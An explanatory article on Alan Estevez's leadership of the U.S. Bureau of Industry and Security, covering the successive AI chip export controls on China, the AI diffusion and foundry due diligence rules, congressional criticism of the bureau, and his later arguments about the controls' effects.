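# Alan Estevez at the Bureau of Industry and Security: AI chip controls, his case for them, and the shift under Jeffrey Kessler

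## Who is Alan Estevez, and what does the Bureau of Industry and Security do?

Alan Estevez is an American national-security official who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from April 2022 to January 2025. BIS is the agency of the U.S. Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under Estevez, it issued the first country-wide limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Days before he left, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which set licence terms for such chips worldwide. His successor under President Trump, Jeffrey Kessler, has since undone part of that work.

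Before joining the bureau, Estevez spent 36 years at the Defense Department and was the first career official to hold its Senate-confirmed post of assistant secretary for logistics and materiel readiness, according to *Alan Estevez*, his profile at Covington, the law firm where he now works. In his last Pentagon post, as second-in-command for acquisition, technology and logistics, he oversaw more than 40,000 people and about $300 billion a year in contract spending. He then moved to the consultancy Deloitte.

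Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, recruited Estevez on a video call of about 45 minutes. He told the story in January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025). He first declined, and Raimondo told him the call would go on until he said yes. The next day Ash Carter, a former defense secretary and his mentor, called to tell him he was taking the job. The Senate confirmed him on 31 March 2022 and he took the oath on 19 April, according to the Wikipedia article *Alan Estevez*. At the CSIS event, he admitted that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had either.

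Estevez, who is not a lawyer, is now a senior adviser at the law firm Covington, which announced his appointment in May 2025 (Covington, 2025). He also advises other companies, according to his profile at CSET (*Alan Estevez*), a Georgetown University research centre where he sits on the advisory board. He still comments on the controls, and in January 2026 Covington relayed his warning that selling advanced chips to China would help it narrow the gap in AI. He helped to build the controls he defends, and he now gives companies paid advice on complying with them.

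### What needs a licence

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Sensitive items appear on the Commerce Control List. Everything else under the bureau's jurisdiction falls into a category called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. Even items on the control list can often be exported without a licence. In 2020 nearly 98 per cent of those exported to China were, according to a critical review of BIS by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), first released in December 2023.

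Thea Kendler, who ran the bureau's licensing arm under Estevez, gave Congress a full list of the exports to China that need a licence in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023). Military and spacecraft items need one, and the statute sets a policy of denying it. Exporters also need a licence for every dual-use item that the multilateral export-control regimes cover, and for many ordinary commercial goods bound for a military user. They need one for any item if they know it will go to Chinese military intelligence or into certain programmes for weapons of mass destruction, or if the buyer is on the Entity List.

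The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. To add an organisation, the government needs specific facts showing that it is acting against U.S. national security or foreign policy, or is at significant risk of doing so. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments votes on each change. It can add a company by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. A congressional committee's majority staff knew of no Chinese company that had ever successfully challenged its listing in court.

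A listing creates a licence requirement, and each entry sets its own policy for reviewing applications, often a presumption of denial but sometimes a much less strict standard. For Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, the presumption covered only items that could support 5G. For SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, it originally covered only items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Entries at that time also applied only to the named company, not its affiliates, so a lawyer for the AI surveillance firm SenseTime could conclude that only its Beijing unit was restricted. Estevez considered extending listings automatically to majority-owned subsidiaries but decided against it. He told The Wire China in 2026 that some affiliates are harmless, and that the bureau could do its own research and list the ones that were not.

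Many advanced chips never enter the United States, so BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control some goods made abroad. The rule applies when the manufacturer used specified U.S. technology, software or equipment and the product is going to a destination, use or company that BIS has named. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) then needs a BIS licence before it ships, even if neither it nor its customer is American. BIS has written separate versions of the rule for advanced computing chips, for supercomputers in China and for particular companies on the Entity List. Estevez said that some foreign governments preferred Washington to invoke the rule, because they could then blame the Americans for the lost sales. He preferred to keep it in reserve as a threat that made negotiation easier.

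### Who decides

A licence application goes to BIS, and Defense, State and Energy may each review it and recommend an answer. If they disagree, the case moves to the Operating Committee, where career officials from those three departments and Commerce meet under a chair from BIS. The chair listens to the others and decides alone, except on jet-engine hot sections and commercial communications satellites, where a majority can decide. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board under the Commerce Secretary, then to the President.

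Few cases get that far. Of the more than 41,000 applications BIS processed in fiscal year 2021, under 1 per cent reached even the Operating Committee. In fiscal 2019, 380 cases reached it. The departments failed to agree on 179 of them, the chair went against the majority in 23, and 18 were appealed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee majority read such figures as a sign that Commerce may be abusing its position to override the security agencies. The figures are weak evidence for that, since the chair did not go against the majority in about seven out of eight disputes. The complaint about the deadline is stronger. Five days is a short time to build a case on a complicated technology, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the other departments were content.

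The under secretary has no seat in this chain of appeal, though his staff chair its two lowest levels. He influences policy by directing the drafting of rules. Estevez also ordered a full review of the bureau's China controls in 2022. Only the bureau decides how to classify an item, which can determine whether it needs a licence, and the other departments have no formal way to contest the decision. As chair, Commerce also controls which companies come up for Entity List votes.

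Major rules also involved officials above Estevez. He recalled Sunday-afternoon calls with the Commerce Secretary and the National Security Advisor about a single parameter in an export rule, and said he spent far more time in the White House Situation Room than he had expected. When The Wire China asked him in 2026 whether BIS was struggling in its role, he answered that it "has to follow the administration's guidance". His bureau wrote the chip controls of 2022 to 2025, but the White House influenced how far they went.

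### The $23 billion exchange

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had been asking BIS for licensing records since 2020. In January 2023 he warned that the committee might compel their release (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). At a hearing on 28 February, he cited some of the numbers to Estevez, saying that BIS had denied 8 per cent of licence applications for Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved more than $23 billion worth. He asked how that fit with Estevez's assurance that the bureau was doing everything in its power to keep sensitive technology from China's military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression*, 2023).

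Estevez replied that four departments make these decisions together and that the list is "not a blanket embargo". He said Huawei and SMIC each had a specific licensing rule. Huawei's rule, which came from the previous administration, allowed items below the level of 5G and cloud computing. He added that all of it was under assessment.

The licensing decisions discussed in the exchange covered three months, from 3 January to 31 March 2022, according to McCaul's press release, House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) wrongly gave six months in its opening sentence, but January to March further down. The six months belong to an older set of figures that McCaul quoted at the same hearing, roughly $60 billion in licences for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC. The Huawei total ran from 9 November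 2020 to 20 April 2021, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification Huawei Licensing Policy*.

Estevez was defending licences that others had approved. The quarter covered by the $23 billion figure ended on the day the Senate confirmed him, almost three weeks before he took office, and the period covered by the Huawei figures began ten weeks before President Trump's first term ended. By the time of the hearing, though, he had been in charge for ten months, and the Huawei policy was still in place. He could not have rewritten it alone, because all four departments must agree to change an entry, but he gave no hint in his reply that he had tried and failed.

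The totals prove less than McCaul suggested. The South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licenses exports blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023) reported that, of 242 applications, BIS approved 192, denied 19 and returned 31 without a decision. The bureau set out its objections in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee Document* (2023), a note released with the data. Exporters can read the review policy for each listed company, so they seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. A listed company may be only a middleman in the sale. The dollar value is an exporter's estimate for a licence that generally runs four years, and many exporters never use their licences in full.

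A later review by McCaul's majority gave some support to that last point. It put licensed exports of controlled goods from the United States to China at $1.5 billion for all of 2021, far less than the $100 billion in licences for Huawei and SMIC. The two figures do not cover the same goods, because licences for listed companies also include EAR99 items and shipments from third countries. Still, the total value of licences is not a measure of sales. The bureau had less support for describing the approved licences as primarily for low-technology and other items of no significant security concern. By the committee's count, 115 of the 192 included controlled technology.

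### The House majority's review

McCaul had also opened a 90-day review of BIS, and its harsh findings came out on 7 December 2023. The majority concluded that the bureau too often put business ahead of national security, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), and that it routinely ignored the security agencies. The majority attributed this partly to the bureau's place in a department whose purpose is to increase exports. The review called for majority votes in the Operating Committee, a policy of denial for all items controlled for national-security reasons when the buyer is in China, and an across-the-board presumption of denial for listed companies.

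BIS did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* in the trade paper AJOT. Kendler came closest to answering five days later, when she told a subcommittee that BIS and its partner agencies had denied or returned about 26 per cent of the 5,064 applications for China in 2022. They took an average of 90 days on each, compared with 43 for other countries. More than 300 of the roughly 700 Chinese names on the Entity List were added under Biden. She also described the bureau's method as a scalpel, meant to cut off key military technologies and leave ordinary commerce alone.

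Her figure of 26 per cent calls for the same caution as McCaul's 8 per cent. A returned application is not always a refusal, because BIS may return one when a document is missing or when the export needs no licence (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023)). Neither percentage shows whether dangerous technology got through. Records of individual licences might show this, but the Export Control Reform Act keeps them confidential.

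The review is more persuasive when it describes specific cases. A Chinese state institute obtained Intel and Nvidia chips for the country's top nuclear-weapons laboratory. YMTC, a state-owned memory-chip maker, was added to the Entity List only in 2022, after McCaul had pressed for it the year before and had shown Estevez one of its chips inside a Huawei phone at a hearing. But much of the statistical evidence comes from 2017 to early 2022, before Estevez arrived, so the review assesses BIS more than it assesses him. McCaul's majority and BIS disagreed mainly about whether officials should assume that anything militarily useful sold to China would reach its army. The majority wanted that assumption, while BIS wanted to keep judging each transaction individually.

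Estevez also oversaw export controls on Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS built a coalition of 38 nations to restrict exports to Russia. Estevez said most of that work was done before he arrived; he then tightened the controls repeatedly. By September 2023 U.S. exports to Russia had fallen 86 per cent by value, Kendler testified, but world exports of microelectronics to Russia had fallen only 56 per cent. Estevez said China did the most to help Russia get around the controls. He also expanded the office that screens foreign technology coming into the United States, which grew from four or five borrowed staff to more than 80. The office banned software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and, in Estevez's last week, key Chinese and Russian components for connected cars.

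## How did the AI chip controls issued under Estevez work?

BIS issued its AI chip controls in four rounds between October 2022 and January 2025, and much of each later round closed gaps in the one before. Earlier controls on China had mostly named particular companies, such as Huawei. To slow China's military use of AI, Estevez had his bureau set limits for the whole country based on what a chip could do.

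### October 2022: a line for all of China

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule, meaning that it took legal effect before the bureau had considered public comments. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it crossed two thresholds at once:

- Processing power of 4,800 or more. Exporters multiplied the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits it handles). A chip reached 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.
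- Data speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more. This was the total rate, in both directions, at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, leaving aside ordinary working memory.

Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different chips on one scale. Exporters had to use the highest result the manufacturer claimed. Many AI chips can also skip zeros, which doubles their advertised speed, but BIS counted only the speed without skipping. Data transfer speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

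BIS reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial. It applied the foreign direct product rule to these chips and wrote a broader version for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Exporters also needed a licence for many less powerful items if they knew the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100,000 trillion 64-bit calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house.

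The other half of the rule covered chipmaking. BIS controlled exports of certain advanced manufacturing machines and required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that an exporter knew would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Americans also needed a licence to support such factories, even when the equipment was foreign and outside the bureau's usual jurisdiction. If a factory in China was owned by a company from the US or an allied country, BIS reviewed licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

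### The H800 and the wrong parameter

The rule covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by lowering either number. Nvidia lowered the data speed and sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the link between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H800 kept the H100's processing power for AI work, which was more than three times the threshold, but needed no licence.

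DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its language model on H800s. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Estevez at CSIS in January 2025, attributed its use of those chips to the mistaken threshold and described the model as competitive with Meta's in some respects. Estevez had just acknowledged the error, saying, "We realized we had the parameter wrong." He had asked chipmakers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, what makes a chip good for AI.

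DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that a small mistake in a threshold can undo much of a control. Nvidia legally designed advanced chips to stay within BIS's limits, and DeepSeek used them. Its success therefore does little to show that China could do without advanced American chips.

### October 2023: power and density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-speed threshold. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, used two measures instead. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is the same product of operations and bit length as before. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with an advanced process.

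A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its density
- TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres needed a licence only if their total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more. BIS added performance density as a criterion so that buyers could not get around the TPP limit by using a larger number of small, efficient chips. Exporters could ship some of the less powerful chips under a new licence exception if they notified BIS 25 days beforehand.

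The table applies both tests to four Nvidia chips, including the H20 and H200, which came out after the second rule. The TPP figures use Nvidia's 16-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second, and the densities assume a chip area of 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China under 2022 test? | Licence for China under 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
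| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The new test covered the H800, so Nvidia designed another chip to fall just under the limit. This chip, the H20, was 32 points short of 2,400 TPP, and its density was too low to meet the remaining condition. It had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but plenty of fast memory, which suits inference, the work of running a finished model. Neither test counted memory speed, so BIS had corrected its measure of chips for training but left a gap for chips that run models. BIS later wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20.

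The H200 has the H100's processing power with more and faster memory. When the Trump administration allowed its sale to China, Estevez told The Wire China that the chip was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a new ceiling of 21,000 TPP for case-by-case review and added a limit on memory speed.

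The 2023 rule also covered more countries. BIS had learned that Chinese companies could buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, so it required a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, but presumed approval for most buyers there.

Companies had sent in 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. Some complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it and that BIS had consulted too little. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but simplified the test for which chips it covered anyway. It defended the limited consultation by saying that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That is a fair reason for haste, though haste also helps explain why the 2022 rule left Nvidia able to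 sell the H800 to China.

### December 2024: memory and tools

China could also make its own AI chips. Its factories had no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, so they used older machines and printed a single layer in several passes. Estevez said that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had tried this method in the 2010s before moving to EUV machines. The method wastes many chips and makes little commercial sense, but a subsidised factory can keep running at a loss.

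BIS responded on 2 December 2024 by controlling more of the tools used for this method. It also controlled high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly. The threshold was a data rate of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, which covered all high-bandwidth memory then in production. The control applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still ship the H20 with its memory attached.

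At the same time, the bureau added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, about 120 of them toolmakers by Estevez's count. He wanted to deny the toolmakers the parts they needed to copy foreign machines. The bureau also used the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to more tools and memory made abroad, including by South Korean companies.

The Congressional Research Service found several weak points in the controls. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, stayed on a BIS list of trusted buyers, who could receive certain goods without individual licences, until December 2024. Changxin Memory Technologies, which led China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American equipment. Each round of controls also took a long time to prepare, which let Chinese companies that saw it coming stockpile. BIS seems to have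 known which technologies mattered but been slow to restrict some of the companies that wanted them.

### January 2025: the AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025. BIS had based its earlier controls on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help a hostile military. The new rule focused on the large clusters of thousands of linked chips that developers need to train the most powerful models, and on the models themselves. BIS wanted most such clusters built in countries where it saw little risk of diversion (the transfer of a legally exported item to a buyer who is not allowed to have it).

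**Country groups.** The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement according to the country:

- Eighteen partners, among them Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, could buy with almost no limits. The exemption covered companies that were both located and headquartered in those countries or the United States.
- For Macau and 22 countries including China, Russia and Iran, BIS presumed denial. The full list is in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary.
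- All other countries, from India and Israel to Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, could buy within limits. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the partners, so the other 17 fell into this middle group.

The rule capped each country in the middle group at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, according to AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). At 15,824 TPP each, that is about 49,900 H100s. BIS presumed approval up to the cap and denial beyond it. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled, to about 99,800 H100s. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap.

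A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or almost exactly 1,700 H100s. In a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, the bureau described this as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The exporter had to sell directly to the user. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a firm could not increase its allowance by setting up more subsidiaries.

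Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, which were data-centre operators vetted in advance by BIS. Their chips did not count against the country cap. A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could seek one approval for data centres in many countries. Companies from the middle group, and others that preferred it, could seek approval country by country. Each of these approvals had a separate allowance that would reach about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

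In return, operators had to meet security requirements covering ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). These requirements included FedRAMP High, the U.S. government's standard for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators with the multi-country approval also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site.

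A cloud company with the multi-country approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would need to keep at least 500,000 at home and could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries.

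**Closed model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Models with published weights were exempt, and the threshold would rise as those models improved. Companies from the United States and partner countries could store controlled weights in secure facilities abroad, except in the embargoed countries. BIS would by default deny licences to everyone else. The control also applied to models trained abroad on controlled American chips.

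None of this stopped foreign customers from using a finished model over the internet. The rule did address remote access, meaning renting computing power from a data centre abroad instead of buying chips. Companies that bought chips under the partner-country exemption had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training a model above the threshold unless BIS agreed.

### The dispute over the diffusion rule

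Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" on the day BIS released it, and objected that it would control technology already common in gaming computers. That example was weak because, outside the embargoed countries, BIS had exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's broader complaint of overreach was stronger, because the rule gave one bureau a say in where the world's large data centres were built, including those of friendly countries that had done nothing to prompt it.

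In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule. They argued that it burdened American companies and would push buyers towards cheap, unregulated Chinese substitutes, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. BIS, by then under Kessler, complained in May that the rule would reduce dozens of countries to second-tier status.

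Estevez defended the rule at CSIS the day after its release. "Normal business can go on," he said. He said a bank building its own server farm would not need a licence, and buyers almost anywhere could get large numbers of chips through licences, approved operators, agreements between governments or American cloud companies. He also pointed out that companies would not have to comply for 120 days, and that the incoming administration could change the rule in that time.

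The rule's numbers support him on volume, since a single approved company could eventually install more than six times as many chips in a country as that country's entire basic cap. But BIS could refuse or delay approval, and a government planning its own AI industry had reason to dislike depending on it. The critics' point about Chinese suppliers was weaker in the short run, because China had few chips to spare for export. Allen had heard from someone in contact with Huawei's supply chain that its main chip manufacturer was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, and that only about a fifth of the chips worked. The senators may have been right over a longer period, since a country that expects to run into an American cap has a reason to help a rival supplier grow.

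BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so neither side's predictions were tested. Estevez still defended most of it in 2026, telling The Wire China that he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" but thought it "laid out a good methodology". He said a vetted company in a country with an agreement could get more chips than it would need in a short period, as long as it protected them and controlled who used them remotely. In the Middle East, he worried more about China using the chips remotely than about the chips being diverted.

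### The foundry due diligence rule

While BIS was trying to control where finished chips went, Huawei had been getting AI chips from a foundry outside China. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC-made silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei had been under strict controls on foreign-made chips since 2020, so it could not have placed the order openly. The part reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Allen said he had heard that TSMC had made the great majority of all 910Bs, and Estevez replied that TSMC had worked with BIS to stop the supply.

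The existing rules depended heavily on what a foundry knew. Another company can join several pieces of silicon and add memory, so the foundry may never see the finished product. A front company could also misstate a chip's purpose or performance, and the foundry had no simple way to check.

With the foundry due diligence rule, released on 15 January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof. It presumed that any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below was a controlled AI chip for data centres. A foundry could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

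- The designer was one that BIS had approved, or one from a list of trusted countries that qualified for a temporary authorisation while it applied.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirmed the transistor count.

A foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the silicon and the manufacturing process, without trusting the customer's description. The limit was high enough to allow ordinary phone and computer chips but below the count of large AI processors such as the H100, which has about 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS set the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Foundries also had to report to BIS their sales to designers that had only the temporary authorisation. BIS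 added Sophgo to the Entity List the same week, but Huawei kept the silicon that TSMC had already delivered.

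## What did Estevez argue about AI chips, China and his bureau's resources?

Estevez defended the chip controls on military grounds. He told The Wire China that American forces should never go into a fair fight, and he compared having the best AI chips to having better radar. At CSIS in January 2025, he said AI would improve an army's command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons. He expected the next generation of models to help with cyber warfare and biological development too. He accepted that China, as a sovereign country, could modernise its armed forces, but not with American technology.

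The cyber forecast has come true sooner than the biological one. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, told the Senate in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model was a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber operations, and that similar moments in biology were probably still ahead (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2024 that he could not tell what a Chinese buyer would do with an AI chip, because China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries. He therefore wanted a "technological cut line", with everything above it barred from China, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. Companies would know where the line was and could plan accordingly. He said targeting named firms was a game of whack-a-mole, because the firms changed and the government had to start again.

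Estevez had largely adopted the assumption that any AI chip sold to China might reach its army. McCaul's majority wanted the same assumption applied to all militarily useful goods. But because the chip controls set clear limits, Nvidia could design chips that fell just below them, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

Estevez never claimed that the controls would stop China. He told CSIS that he sometimes felt he was running down an alley throwing garbage cans behind him. Slowing China this way would help only if the United States kept advancing, which was a job for other parts of government and for industry. In WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*, he described export controls as defence and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, as offence. He told The Wire China that there would be no point in restricting a product once China could make one as good.

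### Questions before a new control

Estevez said his bureau went through a checklist before each major control:

- What is the control meant to achieve?
- Is it likely to work, "or are we kidding ourselves?"
- Can BIS enforce it?
- What will it do to American industry?
- Does the United States need its allies to join?
- How is the other country likely to retaliate?

He had given exporters a similar list in March 2024, in *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, with "collateral consequences" in place of retaliation.

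The bureau was poorly equipped to check later whether it had answered the second question correctly. Kevin Wolf, who ran its licensing arm under President Obama, told Congress in May 2023 that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate properly whether any of its controls worked. He asked for an office to do that (Wolf, 2023, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*).

Because he prefers negotiating with allies, Estevez also opposes the MATCH Act, a bill that would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Feith supports the bill, arguing that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japan and the Netherlands.

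Since Estevez left, China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. He blames American tariffs, and says that if Beijing had been retaliating for the chip controls, it would have done so when they came out. The timing makes that a reasonable inference, but The Wire China noted that Beijing expanded the restrictions right after the Trump administration announced a new export control on subsidiaries of listed companies. Estevez himself said that China had learned to use chokepoints by watching Washington.

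### Did the controls push China to make its own chips?

Estevez disputed critics' claim that the controls drove China to make technology it used to buy. He said Beijing had already chosen self-reliance in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and would have pursued it whatever Washington did. He granted that the controls probably annoyed Chinese leaders and strengthened their resolve, but insisted that nothing BIS did was speeding China up.

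Anyone can check that the plan came before the controls. Feith adds that China built up its electric-car, solar and high-speed rail industries without facing comparable American controls. But Estevez relied on intelligence to judge whether the controls had sped up China's effort in chips, telling CSIS that he was reading "a lot of readings in other rooms".

Public evidence gives some reason to doubt Estevez on this point. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia held 90 per cent of China's market for AI computing before the controls. Beijing could subsidise domestic chips, but Chinese AI companies were overwhelmingly buying American ones. By cutting off that supply, BIS gave Huawei customers it had not been able to win.

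Huawei has struggled to supply those customers. Feith cited an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would make AI chips with the combined computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. The estimate came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that, like Feith, argues against selling China better chips. Even if Huawei's output were several times higher than estimated, it would still be far below the American total. Feith also said that Huawei's latest AI chip, released in 2026, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

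Estevez told Congress in March 2024 that the chipmaker SMIC had "potentially" broken U.S. law by making 7-nanometre chips with American tools, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. He predicted that the tools would "ossify" and the process would degrade, which was more optimistic than events have justified. Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 processors in 2025, but it had already obtained silicon from TSMC, so it is hard to know how much of that total depended on SMIC.

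President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Feith testified that none had arrived by April 2026, possibly because some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also expects Beijing to keep steering buyers to domestic chips whatever Washington does. This supports Estevez's view that selling chips to China would not have kept it dependent on them. The controls may still have contributed to Beijing's preference for domestic chips, since a country that has been cut off once has good reason not to depend on the same supplier again.

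### Do lost sales weaken American research?

Chip companies argue that sales in China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. When The Wire China put this to Estevez, he quoted Raimondo, "Democracy is good for business," which does not address research budgets. He had taken the problem more seriously in office, when he told CSIS that damaging a company so badly that it could not innovate would also be a national-security risk.

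The AI chip market's growth since then supports Estevez better than his own reply did. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company. Nvidia might have earned still more with free access to China, but it is difficult to argue that the controls left it short of money for research.

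Companies that make chipmaking tools have a stronger complaint, because foreign competitors are ready to take their sales. Wolf warned in 2023 that controls imposed by the United States alone could give those rivals the income to out-innovate American firms. Estevez says he negotiated something close to parity with Japan and the Netherlands. The remaining difference is that American firms may not service restricted machines in China, while Dutch and Japanese firms may. He considered it more important to stop major repairs than routine maintenance, which he thought the Chinese could do themselves.

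Estevez dismissed as "specious" the related argument that America should keep China dependent on its technology. He said China learns a technology, undercuts competitors and then takes over the market, so its dependence lasts only until Chinese firms are ready to do this. He added that a Chinese model running on American chips is really a Chinese system.

### If the controls work, why are Chinese models so close?

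The Wire China's interviewer told Estevez that by some measures Chinese AI companies were about level with their American rivals, though the gap might have widened recently. He replied that BIS had never expected a huge gap and had only tried to keep it as large as it could. He said China was still short of high-end chips and had to link weaker ones together, which cost more and used more power.

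There is public evidence of the shortage. At the CSIS event, Allen cited an interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive named export controls, not money or staff, as his company's biggest problem. Feith said leaders at Alibaba and Tencent had made similar public statements. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total computing power at the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s, including smuggled chips and an estimate for Western cloud services.

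But a large gap in chips alongside a small gap in models is hard to reconcile with Estevez's argument. Good engineers may be able to do more with less compute than he supposed, or the controls may have leaked. DeepSeek legally bought H800s, and other companies have smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Feith also accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Tighter controls are the remedy if leaks explain most of the progress, but they would gain less if engineering does.

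Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Estevez's stated aim was to slow military AI, a narrower goal than holding back Chinese chatbots, so public comparisons of commercial models provide little evidence of whether the controls achieved it. He offered no public evidence that they delayed the Chinese army's use of AI.

### A bureau with old computers

Estevez also argued that BIS lacked the resources to do what Washington now expected of it. In his March 2024 speech, he said the budget for its core export-control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. Exports needing a BIS licence had risen about 126 per cent since 2014. Licence applications had risen from about 20,000 in 2012 to over 40,000 a year, and he told CSIS that they had also become more complex. The rules now ran to 250 pages, compared with the 30 that had once been usual.

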